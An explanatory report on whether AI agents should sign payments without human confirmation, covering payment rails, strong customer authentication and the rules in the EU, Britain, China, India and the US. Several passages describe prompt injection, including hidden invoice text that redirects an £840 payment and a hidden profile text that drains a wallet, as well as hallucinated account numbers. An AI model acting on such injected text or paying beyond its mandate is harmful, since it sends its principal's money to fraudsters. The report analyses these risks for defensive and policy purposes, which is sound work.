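# Should AI agents be allowed to sign transactions without human confirmation, and how can their authority be limited?

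## How an AI agent comes to sign a payment

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and operates other software along the way. It can search a shop's website, read an inbox or fill in a form. With access to a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, it can also spend money. The technical standards for agent payments are new. Four major ones appeared within a single year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a meeting the law firm sponsored in June.

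People disagree about whether an agent should be able to complete a payment that no person has looked at. Some want the law to forbid it. Others would allow it within fixed limits, and still others would let users decide and rely on liability rules to deal with losses. Much of the argument depends on what happens between an instruction such as "pay the invoices" and the money leaving the account.

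### An invoice for £840

Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank, gives the case of a very small business that uses an agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text containing new bank details. The agent follows the text and sends the money to the fraudster without the owner clicking on anything.

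In a slightly adapted version, a small firm lets an agent pay routine invoices of up to £1,000 from its bank account. The owner gave this permission once, when she set the agent up, and she does not look at individual payments. She made no rule about which bank details the agent may use. One morning an invoice for £840 arrives, apparently from a regular supplier.

The firm is the principal, which means the agent acts on its behalf and spends its money. The company that supplies the agent is the agent provider, and it may have built its product on another developer's model. The bank is the payment service provider, a role that a card issuer or wallet company could fill in other cases.

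The agent reads the email and the attachment to work out who wants to be paid, how much, and by when. If it has access to the firm's records, it may look for a matching order. It then forms a plan (pay now, wait for the due date, query the amount) and fills in a proposed transaction with the payee, account number, amount and reference. At this stage the proposal is only data, and no money has moved. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, identifies the next step, the handover from model to execution, as the central difficulty. A model's output is probabilistic and can vary between runs on the same input, while a blockchain executes exactly the transaction it receives. A bank transfer works in much the same way. Unless a name or fraud check stops the payment, the bank sends the money to the account number in the instruction.

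Transaction signing turns the proposal into an instruction the payment system will execute. If a person first approves that specific transaction, with its amount and payee, the payment has had human confirmation. Otherwise the signing is fully automated, as it is for the £840. Settlement follows, when the money passes to the payee. The payment eventually reaches finality, after which nobody can reverse it without the recipient's cooperation.

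### Cards, bank transfers and blockchains

When an agent pays by card, a well-designed system keeps the card number away from it. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a separate role, the credential provider, checks that the agent may use the card and issues a credential of suitably narrow scope. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, uses tokens that work once and only within a set period, according to Nordic APIs' *A Guide to 5 Agent Payment Protocols*. Presenting such a token at the merchant's checkout is the closest equivalent to signing in a card payment. The request then travels through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The card industry calls this approval "authorisation", but payment law uses that word for the payer's own consent.

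The merchant usually gets the money some time later, but the payment isn't final yet. For weeks or months afterward, the cardholder can dispute it on certain grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and the bank can take the money back through a chargeback.

In a bank transfer, the payer's bank sends the money, and the credential is whatever gives access to the account, such as a login, a phone with the bank's app, or an access token for software. Giving the agent the owner's login is a bad idea because the agent could then do everything the owner can. A tidier option might be to use payment initiation services, which are regulated firms that instruct a customer's bank with the customer's consent. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable named these as an existing category that regulators could perhaps adapt for agents.

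British transfers usually arrive within seconds. After that, the sending bank can ask for the money back but generally needs the payee to agree, so the transfer is final almost at once. The RUSI commentary describes two ways a British payer may still be reimbursed, one for unauthorised payments and one for certain frauds. Neither requires the original transfer to be reversed, so a bank takes the loss and the fraudster may well keep the £840.

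On a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers maintains jointly, the payer signs a transaction by using a secret number, the private key, to compute a digital signature over it. The network accepts the signature as proof of the right to spend. Algithami calls the key a bearer asset because whoever possesses it controls the funds, and the owner cannot revoke it as she could a software permission. An agent needs no key to read the ledger or draft transactions, but to sign autonomously it must hold a key or be able to use one held elsewhere.

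Some designs limit this. Several parties can each hold a share of the key, so that none can sign alone. A wallet can also be a program on the blockchain with spending rules in its code, such as the caps per payment, per day and per recipient listed in Panaversity's *Payment Enabled Agents Crash Course*, a training glossary. The glossary also describes how, in x402, a standard for payments by software, the buyer can sign offline and someone else can submit the payment to the blockchain.

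Once the network has finalised the transaction, nobody can undo it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the features of cryptocurrency that bear on AI, along with the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification. An agent can therefore use a wallet without a bank's approval. Allen and colleagues also think the industry has yet to show quantitatively that crypto serves agent payments better than centralised systems do.

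If the small firm made a mistaken £840 payment by card, it might have months to dispute it. With a transfer, the firm would depend on reimbursement or the payee's goodwill, and with a blockchain payment, it could rely only on the payee's goodwill.

### Authentication, authorisation, confirmation and signing

Discussions of agent payments often confuse these four. Authentication means checking who is giving an instruction. The bank does this when the agent connects with the firm's credential. Passing this check shows that the instruction came through the firm's channel, but not that the firm wants to pay this particular invoice.

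Authorisation is the principal's consent to the payment. RUSI notes that under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payer can consent in advance and need not approve every transaction. The agent's owner has consented in advance to a whole class of payments, which is the agent's scope of authority. A record of that scope, often digitally signed, is a mandate. A payment can therefore be authorised without a human confirming it, as direct debits and card subscriptions have been for decades.

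Agent payments differ somewhat from direct debits. *为AI“花钱”定规则 京东发布国内首个智能体自主支付协议* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 on a payment protocol from the Chinese retailer JD, notes that the older permissions are static and long-lasting, whereas an agent's payment requests arise during particular tasks. A JD product manager describes the change as a move from a person pressing "confirm" to a system judging whether a payment matches the user's intent. In JD's example, a user asks for flowers for a friend at no more than 200 yuan. The software converts the request into a mandate and checks the amount, type of goods and payee against it before paying. If the agent tries to buy a 300-yuan bouquet, the system refuses or asks the user.

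In practice, a payment can have some of the four without the rest. A thief with the firm's login can pass authentication and sign a payment that nobody authorised. An owner can glance at a screen showing a fraudster's account number and confirm the payment. When an agent obeys hidden text in an invoice, the payment has a valid credential and falls under the £1,000 limit, but the owner may not have consented to that kind of payment. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and finds the rules unclear about which one a customer grants when setting up an agent.

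### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the £840 goes to the wrong account, perhaps because the scan was poor and the model produced an account number that looks right but appears nowhere on the invoice. This is a hallucinated output, a false value that a model presents as true. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes hallucinated output as plausible but incorrect. In this case, nobody attacked the firm, and the agent understood what the owner wanted.

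An agent that misreads an instruction can get every figure right and still sign a payment the owner did not want. It might treat the yearly renewal of a software licence as "routine" when the owner meant only payments to the firm's regular suppliers. The AP2 documentation also distinguishes misinterpreting a user's request from "hallucinating" product details.

The fraudster in Abbasova's case uses prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The agent may copy the account number accurately, but the account belongs to the fraudster.

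A thief who copies the private key or login can sign payments directly, without using the agent, even if the model works perfectly.

It is useful to distinguish these failures because different controls catch them. A list of approved payee accounts would stop most hallucinated account numbers and most injected ones, but it would not stop payment for the software licence if the firm had paid that vendor before. Identity checks mainly catch thieves. *京东发布国内首个智能体自主支付协议* (杨, 2026) reports that JD's protocol verifies three things at the moment of payment: that the real user will bear the cost, that the agent is the version the user authorised, and that it is running on a trusted device free of malicious programs. A payment triggered by hidden text in an invoice would probably pass all three checks, because the text would not change the user, the version or the device, although JD presents the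 checks as a defence against hijacked agents. Protection would have to come from another part of the design, such as the separate account the agent spends from, which has hard limits on amount, use, duration and payees.

Failures with different causes can also look alike afterwards. In the bank's records, a hallucinated account number and an injected one both appear as an £840 payment to an unfamiliar payee, made with a valid credential. To tell them apart, someone would need the original invoice and probably the agent's logs.

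### Degrees of autonomy

Three scales from 2026 try to grade how much an agent does alone. Mills uses five roles from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The roles describe the human, so the "consultant" at the third level is a person who gives guidance while the AI leads. JD uses six levels, L0 to L5, and concentrates on L3 and L4.

The Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body, issued a convention on agent payments in August. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026), a report on the convention, lists three stages of development, two of them autonomous. The association itself uses the names of the two autonomous stages to define which services its members must report to it before launch.

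The definitions of JD's L1 and L2 are less certain. In *JD.com's A2P2 Protocol*, the blogger WDSEGA describes L1 as the AI finding products while a person pays, and L2 as the AI starting a payment that a person confirms. The post's account of L4 differs from JD's own wording, so its descriptions of L1 and L2 may also be inaccurate. The table roughly matches the scales by who approves each payment.

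| Who approves the payment | Mills | JD | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes or confirms every payment; AI at most advises or plans | L1 operator, L2 collaborator, L3 consultant | L0, L1 | Agent-assisted |
| AI prepares the payment; a person signs off | L4 approver | L2 | Agent-assisted |
| Nobody, within limits set in advance | L5 observer | L3 (a single task), L4 (any payment within preset ranges) | Autonomous under preset conditions |
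| Nobody, with broad limits or none | No equivalent | L5 | Autonomous under broad conditions |

Fully automated signing begins in the third row. Four of Mills's five roles fall short of that point, and the last is an observer who has set boundaries beforehand. Half of JD's levels are beyond it. The small firm's owner is an observer on Mills's scale, and her agent is at about L4 on JD's scale and in the association's second stage.

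Mills's approver authorises "key steps", which might not include each payment. An owner could approve her agent's payment plan for the month and never see a single transfer. At JD's L3, by contrast, the user's consent is fairly specific because she has asked for one particular thing, but she has not approved the actual amount or payee when the money is sent.

### What still asks for a click in late 2026

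Most AI agent payments still require the user's confirmation, though companies now offer several ways to avoid that step. Caixin Global's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reported in March that most systems were agent-assisted, and that AI Pay, from the Chinese payment company Alipay, required the user's confirmation. 星岛头条's *支付宝推中国首个AI Agent商业协定* (2026) reported that Alipay had also announced a delegated mode in January, in which the user sets a time window, a price cap and a range of merchants, and the AI can then book a flight or a hotel while the user is offline.

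Alipay had three modes for agent payments by June 2026, according to the technology column *Agent想花我的钱，要先过信任这一关* (唐辰同学, 2026). The user can tap to confirm key transactions, write rules (such as automatic payment for physical goods under 200 yuan), or give the agent a spending quota. Alipay claims 300 million agent payments in total, but this figure does not separate out those made without a tap.

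UnionPay, the Chinese card network, was more cautious. UnionPay International's *中國銀聯發布智能體支付開放協議框架* (2026) describes a test, open only to users on a whitelist, in which a traveller asked an AI assistant for a flight from Shanghai to Beijing and picked one of its suggestions. The assistant then paid with the traveller's credit card.

The record elsewhere is mixed. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, and Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that US use of it was low and stagnant throughout. In June, Visa announced that it would bring card payments into OpenAI's products, with spending limits, approved merchant categories and required approvals (Jiang, 2026, *AI agents set to revolutionize payment biz*). On the same day, Mastercard unveiled a service for payments between machines. x402 has reportedly carried more than 150 million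 transactions, but the Clifford Chance notes report that volume has since fallen markedly and that incentives are suspected of having inflated the early numbers.

Mills finds that more than half of survey respondents at financial firms were piloting or deploying some kind of agent, mostly in limited roles under human oversight. The payments analyst Wang Pengbo told 杜 in August that fully autonomous payment had not yet reached large scale in China. The chief executive of Ant Group, which owns Alipay, said in September that winning users' trust in agent transactions would take time, according to 聯合新聞網's *從KYC到「KYA」！AI支付進入場景落地比拼時期* (2026).

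## Where rules already require a person to approve payments

No general law in the European Union, Britain, China, India or the United States forbids an AI agent to sign a payment. But under older rules in the EU, Britain and India, a person often still has to take part. These rules require banks to check who is paying, in principle for each online payment, usually with a fingerprint, a passcode or a tap on a phone. A new rule in China requires autonomous payment services to be reported to an industry body. The United States has no federal equivalent of the European check.

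All five let a payer agree in advance to at least some later payments. They differ mainly on whether the bank must identify the payer again when each payment goes out. An agent's payment can therefore be legally authorised and still be blocked for lack of authentication.

### The European Union today

The EU's current payments law is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. Its consent rules give agents considerable freedom. Taylor Wessing's *agentic ai in payments* (2026) explains that a customer's contract with a bank can let one act of consent cover a series of payments.

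Authentication is a separate, stricter requirement. For most online payments, the bank must apply strong customer authentication (SCA), which means checking at least two independent factors from three categories: something the payer knows (such as a password), something the payer has (such as a registered phone) and something the payer is (such as a face scan).

Online payments also require dynamic linking. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee, and the payer's approval generates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The technical standards under PSD2 allow one code for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the listed payees.

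Suppose the small firm with the £840 invoice were in Ireland and owed €840 instead. The owner agreed months ago that her agent could pay routine invoices, and under her contract with the bank that may well count as valid consent. When the agent submits the transfer, the bank still has to authenticate her, so she has to confirm the payment of €840 to a named payee on her phone. If the agent collected the week's invoices into a batch, she could approve them all at once, though she would then see a total and a list rather than a single payment.

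The rules don't mention software agents, but their definitions make it difficult for an agent to supply the two factors itself. The law firm Ashurst notes that the factors are "generally based on human interaction". A knowledge factor is something *only* the user knows, so a password that the owner has given to her agent arguably no longer qualifies. A face or fingerprint belongs to a person. Dynamic linking exists to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and it is hard to see how a program's awareness would serve that purpose. This problem remains even if one argues that a user could act through software, just as a company, which is also a "user", always acts through somebody.

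Lawyers have proposed ways around the problem, and Pinsent Masons and Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* list the same three. The customer could authenticate once and have the result stored as a token for the agent to use later. She could complete SCA when she signs up for the service and authorise the agent from then on. Or she could add certain merchants to a list of trusted payees, so that later payments to them need no further authentication.

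The first two look weak for payments whose details aren't known yet, because a code tied to a specific amount and payee can't be produced at sign-up if the agent will choose both later. Solicitors Journal also cautions that such models must satisfy the SCA requirements in substance as well as form. The trusted-payee list has a stronger legal basis because it is an actual exemption in the technical standards. Several other exemptions could also let an agent pay without a person's approval.

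| Exemption under PSD2's technical standards | Main condition | Would it cover the €840 invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | The payer has put the payee on a list, using SCA | Yes, if the supplier is on the list |
| Recurring payments | Same amount to the same payee, with SCA for the first | Only if every invoice is identical |
| Low-value online payments | Up to €30 each, with SCA again after €100 in total or five payments | No |
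| Low-risk payments | Up to €500 at most, depending on the provider's fraud rate | No |
| Secure corporate payments | A dedicated process for business customers that regulators accept as equally secure | Possibly, if the bank offers one and the firm is a company |

Banks don't have to apply any of these exemptions. Even when they do, an agent that buys a €20 book without a person's approval may need approval for a similar purchase a few days later, because it has made five purchases since a person last approved one.

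The trusted-payee exemption fits the invoice case well. If the bank's list records the supplier's account number, a payment to new bank details falls outside the exemption, and the bank has to ask the owner. She would be asked to approve the payment that the hidden text had altered, but not payments to the supplier's usual account.

The exemptions also help explain why companies can sell such different products under the same law. Freshfields (2026) describes some services that ask the customer to check and confirm the agent's proposal, and others with no meaningful human review at the point of payment. In one model, the customer loads money into an "AI wallet" and the agent spends up to a cap. The cap limits how much the agent can lose but doesn't by itself remove the duty to authenticate, so a European provider of such a wallet would still need an exemption or some other legal route for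 each payment.

### The EU's new regulation

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive, PSD3, will replace PSD2. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. It could still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

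The PSR will enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months later. If it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of the relevant rules should start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, PSD2 governs agent payments.

The compromise text of the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April states that the requirements for strong customer authentication (SCA), such as a tap on the phone to approve a payment, should not change substantially. Banks must apply SCA when the payer places an order for an electronic payment, and for online orders they must link it to a specific amount and payee. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) states that this is because the user should know, at all times, the amount and the payee of the transaction being authorised.

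The text also covers setting up an agent. It requires SCA when a customer orders a tokenised card online, the kind of credential many agents use, or raises a spending limit. An agent would therefore normally need its principal's approval for a bigger budget.

The April text requires the same link to amount and payee when a payment goes through a payment initiation service, so using one doesn't avoid the requirement.

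#### Why an agent's purchase is probably not "merchant-initiated"

SCA does not apply to one large group of payments, called merchant-initiated transactions, and agent providers would like agents' payments to be included. For example, when a streaming service charges a subscriber's card each month, the merchant starts the payment and the subscriber does nothing. The customer may have to authenticate when she gives the merchant permission, but not for the charges that follow.

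PSD2 does not define a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). The PSR will define it, in Article 3(67) of the October text. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026), who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, applies that definition to a purchase made by an AI agent. He concludes that a purchase the customer asked for fails several parts of the definition.

The first is who triggers the payment. If a customer tells her agent "buy me this", the payer has triggered the payment, even though software did the clicking. The second is who holds the permission. The definition requires a mandate from the payer to the *payee*, based on an agreement between those two. The regulation uses "mandate" only for this kind of permission, which is narrower than the record of an agent's authority described earlier. A shopper usually gives permission to her agent instead.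 In JD's example of the flowers for under 200 yuan, the florist holds no standing permission from the user.

Article 91 is a further obstacle because it exempts payee-initiated payments from SCA only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

Berryman's short post is one practitioner's reading of a text that is not yet law. But the April compromise text supports his reading (the same provisions are Articles 3(56) and 85 there), and he reports that the definition has not changed in substance since.

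The case is harder when the agent acts on an old instruction. Suppose the owner told it in January to reorder printer paper whenever stocks run low, and it places an order in June. The first objection is weaker here because she did nothing in June to trigger the payment, but the others still apply. She gave her permission to the agent, not to the stationery shop. The law also seems to put the agent on her side of the transaction. Under the agreed text of PSD3, in the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), a payment starts either with the payer "or on his/her behalf", or with the payee. An agent that buys paper for the firm is acting on the firm's behalf. So the June order probably doesn't count as a payment started by the payee either, although Berryman discusses only purchases that the customer requested.

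Labelling an agent's purchase as started by the merchant doesn't remove the requirement for a person to approve it. 3-D Secure, the messaging standard that online card payments pass through, has a code that a merchant could use to apply this label, but Berryman points out that the code only records what the sender claims the payment is.

#### The routes that remain

On Berryman's reading, the only remaining option is a standing mandate to the merchant itself. The customer gives a particular shop permission to charge her card. Giving that permission requires SCA if she does it remotely and her bank or card issuer is involved, but later charges don't.

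This works well for a supplier that decides when to charge, such as an electricity company. It is less clear whether SCA applies when the customer's agent places each order and the shop then charges the card under its standing mandate. The shop sends the payment request, but the agent's order could count as involvement by the payer, which would make SCA necessary again. The arrangement also doesn't help an agent that compares twenty unfamiliar shops and picks the cheapest, which is much of what agents are supposed to be good at.

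Bank transfers get a similar route. Under Article 85a of the April text, a payer's bank can make transfers at a payee's request, without SCA each time, if several conditions all hold:

- the payer and the payee have an agreement on how often payments fall due and how much they are, including when the amount may vary;
- the payer has agreed that the bank will carry out those transfers, and used SCA to set this up;
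- the payer has to do nothing further to start each transfer.

The small firm could make such an agreement with each regular supplier. The supplier would request €840, and the bank would pay it under a standing instruction. A stranger's email with new bank details wouldn't count as a request under any of these agreements, so it wouldn't trigger a payment. But the agent would have little left to do, though it might still check invoices and flag unusual ones. A recital would make this route available as soon as the regulation enters into force, well before most of its other provisions apply.

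*Agentic Payments* (2026), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, similarly suggests that preset limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payment methods, will probably restrict the autonomy of agents in general, rather like a direct debit mandate. This is a plausible description of how products will work, but the comparison fails legally because a direct debit mandate authorises the payee to collect money, while an agent's mandate authorises the agent to send it.

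The exemptions in the European Banking Authority's (EBA) draft technical standards may matter more to agent providers than anything Parliament votes on in December. The EBA must submit new standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force. It may base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of a payment, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. That list does not include whether a person or a program placed the order, and the EBA must take technological neutrality into account. An exemption for low-risk payments by companies would therefore be easier to justify than one written specifically for AI agents. A recital already gives payments initiated by legal persons as an example of low risk, and such an exemption would cover a company's agent without mentioning agents.

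#### Wallets without a provider

All these duties fall on payment service providers. If an agent pays in stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency) from a wallet that a company holds for the customer, that company may well be providing a payment service. Under the PSD3 text, transferring "electronic money tokens", such as euro stablecoins, on behalf of clients could count as one, with some exclusions. If the agent itself holds the private key and signs directly on the blockchain, there may be no provider involved, and so no one with a duty to authenticate the payer. Oddly, European law may not require a person to approve these payments, which become final within moments, even though it requires approval for payments that might still be refunded.

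### Britain

Britain kept PSD2's rules after leaving the EU, mostly in the Payment Services Regulations 2017. A payment counts as authorised under regulation 67 if the payer has consented, in the form agreed with the provider, to that payment or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer normally consents beforehand and can withdraw consent for future payments in the series.

So a one-time permission for "routine invoices below £1,000" can satisfy regulation 67. (Who bears the loss if a payment turns out to fall outside the permission is a matter for the refund rules.)

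SCA comes from a different part of the same regulations and applies when the payment is started. Ashurst interprets both the British and EU rules as requiring SCA when an agent initiates a payment for the payer or sets up a mandate for merchant-initiated transactions, unless an exemption or exclusion applies. The British exemptions are similar to those in the table above, with limits in pounds. If the owner's agent sends £840 by bank transfer to a payee outside her trusted list, her bank will ordinarily have to ask her to authenticate the payment.

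British open banking already has a fairly good model for delegated payments. In a variable recurring payment, the customer authenticates once and sets limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month. A regulated firm can then send payments within those limits without a new check each time. Banks can do this because they treat the recipient as a trusted payee. An agent could use the same arrangement to pay known suppliers, but, like similar European arrangements, it is much less useful for paying someone new.

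Britain's rules are likely to change, perhaps sooner than the EU's. The Treasury said in its National Payments Vision of November 2024 that it would move the authentication requirements out of legislation and into the FCA's rulebook, which is easier to amend. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (October 2026) reported that the FCA plans a framework covering an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority is the important item because a rule that accepted a properly limited mandate in place of authenticating each payment would remove the main legal obstacle to fully automated signing in Britain.

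In an analysis of online payments, the law firm Pinsent Masons argues that SCA was designed for payments that people start and is poorly suited to agents making many transactions for one consumer. It predicts new rules on consent and authorisation. Law firms advise the companies that would benefit from such rules, so their view of what is "needed" deserves some caution, but the mismatch Pinsent Masons describes is hard to dispute. Until the FCA changes the rules, British banks must keep applying SCA to agent payments.

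### China

China has the most specific measure on autonomous payments, though it is fairly light. The Payment and Clearing Association of China's August 2026 convention requires members to report, before launch, any service in either of the two stages it defines as autonomous. The requirement does not cover agent-assisted payments.

The duty to report a service applies once, before the service starts. It doesn't require users to approve each payment, and reporting a service is different from obtaining a licence for it. The convention is also self-regulatory, so it binds companies only as members of the association and lacks the force of a statute or a central bank regulation. Even so, Chinese payment companies operate under close supervision, and few would want to be known for ignoring the convention.

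The Implementation Opinions on AI agents that Chinese authorities issued in May also classify the decisions an agent may face. Chinese "opinions" are policy documents that show ministries and companies where regulation is heading. Regulators may later turn them into binding rules, but a payment company's enforceable duties come mainly from laws, regulations and the central bank's measures.

Those measures have long allowed small payments with little checking. Rules that the People's Bank of China issued in 2015, for payments from balances held with companies such as Alipay, set daily limits according to the strength of the check. With two factors including a digital certificate or electronic signature, the customer and the company could agree their own limit. With two weaker factors the limit was 5,000 yuan a day, and with fewer than two it was 1,000 yuan, if the company promised to cover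 losses. Alipay's option of automatic payment for goods under 200 yuan is well within the lowest limit. Chinese users were therefore making payments without a password for years before agents arrived, which may partly explain why Alipay could introduce a delegated mode so early.

### India

India's approach is closest to Europe's. The Reserve Bank of India's directions on authentication, issued in September 2025 and in effect since April 2026, require at least two distinct factors for domestic digital payments unless an exemption applies. Except when someone pays with a physical card at a terminal, at least one factor must be created or proven for that particular transaction. This is usually a one-time password sent by text message. The directions bind banks and other payment companies, so an agent provider can't avoid them by contract.

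A standing permission doesn't satisfy the general rule, because the rule requires a factor unique to each transaction, which a customer can't give in advance. It is allowed under the exemption for recurring payments, which Indian rules call e-mandates. The customer authenticates when she sets up the mandate, and later payments of up to 15,000 rupees (a little over £100) don't need a second factor. The limit is 100,000 rupees for a few categories, such as insurance premiums and credit card bills.

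Unlike the European exemptions, the e-mandate rules require that the customer get a notice at least 24 hours before each debit and be able to opt out of it. The customer therefore has a chance to stop every payment without having to approve any. A day's delay hardly matters when an agent is paying invoices due next week, but it could make the arrangement useless for an agent that has found a cheap flight.

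India's instant payment system, UPI, also lets a customer authenticate once to set aside a sum for one merchant, who can then take several payments from it. This resembles the EU's standing mandate to the merchant, but with a fixed limit on the total, and it suits an agent that buys repeatedly from the same merchant.

A Unified Agent Protocol for payments by AI agents has also been proposed. While it remains a proposal, the Reserve Bank's two-factor rule and its exemptions determine what an Indian agent can sign without a person's approval.

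### The United States

No general US federal rule requires a person to confirm each payment or a bank to authenticate the payer with two factors every time. Many American banks ask for a code when a payment looks risky, but they do so under their own security policies, their contracts and supervisory guidance. The federal bank regulators' joint guidance of 2021 recommends multi-factor authentication or equally strong controls where the risk is high, but it imposes no duty comparable to SCA for each transaction.

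The main consumer rule, Regulation E, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It requires written authorisation, signed or similarly authenticated, for "preauthorized" transfers, meaning those that recur at substantially regular intervals, such as gym membership fees. The consumer gives this authorisation once, in advance, and has a right to notice if the amounts vary. The requirement would often not apply to an agent that buys different things at irregular times. The rest of Regulation E mainly covers what happens after a disputed transfer, including whether the person who made it had the consumer's authority.

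Regulation E protects consumers, so it wouldn't cover the small firm. Under state law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the test for business transfers is whether the customer authorised the payment order, or whether the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed. That procedure could require the owner to approve every transfer. It could also let software send orders with a digital credential and without human review, as large companies have done for decades to pay suppliers.

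The US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law on the related matter of contracts, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Congress had much simpler programs in mind, and the proviso leaves open when a mistaken or manipulated agent's act is attributable to its principal. But letting an agent order and pay for paper without a person's approval does not in itself break any federal rule.

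## The case for banning signatures without human confirmation

A ban would require a person to approve each specific payment before an agent could sign it. The general argument for it comes from research on AI agents of every kind. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025) sort agents into five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model picks between branches of a program, chooses which tools to run and with what inputs, and decides whether to keep going. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They compare the levels on values such as accuracy, safety and security, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They find no clear benefit in the top level.

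Payments are a minor example in the paper, which states that an agent connected to a bank account for shopping "would be in a position to drain the bank account".

Their conclusion applies to payments less directly than the title suggests. They reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The small firm's invoice agent uses tools its provider wrote, so it belongs one level below full autonomy, even though nobody looks at its payments. Some newer agents are closer to full autonomy. TechNode Global reports that Alipay's payment service works with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and with Claude Code, both of which can write and run code.

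The argument for keeping a chance to refuse does apply to transactions. In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by checking one warning system against another. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that humans need to keep the ability to say "no". When an agent pays without asking, its owner loses the last chance to stop the payment.

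### Who wants confirmation for payments

Consumer advisers mostly want people to confirm purchases themselves. The German computer magazine *c't*, in advice that ArcaMax (2026) carried, tells shoppers to "always confirm purchases manually". ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* recommends requiring approval before every purchase where the settings allow it, and using a service only for research if it has no such controls. This advice is for people who have a choice, and it does not call for a law.

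Six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned in September 2026 that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing or spend too much. The proposals reported in The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* cover disclosure, transparency and data protection, but they do not include a ban either.

Some wallet designers go further, at least in their own products. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, has the slogan "Agents propose. Humans sign. Hardware enforces." CoinFello, which writes about AI agents for crypto, wants every agent to show the user a readable proposal and wait for approval. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recommends what he calls a human confirmation firewall for wallets connected to AI. He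 would allow up to $100 a day without confirmation.

Alipay required users to confirm transactions when it opened its payment service to OpenClaw-type agents. This was a product decision, not a requirement of Chinese law, and the company also offers modes that let users skip confirmation.

### The argument, premise by premise

#### Some payments cannot be undone

If an agent pays the wrong account by card, the bank can often fix the mistake, but nobody can do so on a blockchain. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* describes the problem this way: "No bank to call. No transaction to reverse. No dispute to file." LambdaClass has no reason to exaggerate the risk, since it is presenting a programming kit for agents that sign on their own.

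But a permanent loss can still be small. An agent whose wallet holds $50 can lose no more than $50. A delay can also provide much of the protection that confirmation does. If the software announces a payment and waits a day before signing, much as India requires notice before recurring debits, the owner can stop one payment without approving all the others. And the argument from finality gives little reason to ban unconfirmed card payments.

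#### Agents err in ways their makers cannot predict

According to LambdaClass, an agent might invent an address, misplace a decimal point, or read "send 100" as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) when the user meant 100 dollars. Basu (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready*, gives a price of $2,020 per ether in March, at which the agent would have sent about $202,000 instead of $100. Basu also reports Buterin's description of an attack in which hidden text in another user's public profile makes the agent send that user all its coins.

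LambdaClass argues that each failure is unlikely but that failures become certain over millions of operations. This is true for users as a group. If, hypothetically, one payment in a million went wrong, five million payments would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one error, while a firm paying 500 invoices a year would face an annual risk of about 0.05%. Mistakes by human clerks also become certain at that scale, so supporting a ban also requires comparing the error rates of agents and humans.

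People can limit the damage from an error without predicting it. A program outside the model that refuses any payment above £1,000 will stop the misplaced decimal point and the ether mix-up, whatever happened inside the model. It won't stop payment of the £840 invoice with a fraudster's account number; that requires a check on the payee.

#### A person who sees the amount and payee can stop some errors

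Buterin supports confirmation because "humans and LLMs fail in distinct ways". He would require both to agree before a risky action, and would let the human override the model only with more friction or a delay. If one in every 1,000 payments an agent proposes is wrong and the owner catches half of those errors, one wrong payment gets through for every 2,000 proposed. If she catches nine in ten, one gets through for every 10,000. The benefit depends on how often she notices the particular errors the agent makes, and a well-forged invoice might fool both of them.

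He tried a version of this with email, asking his agent to send a message that looked like a scam. The model refused the first time and only warned him the second time. He still wanted human confirmation because later attacks could be more sophisticated.

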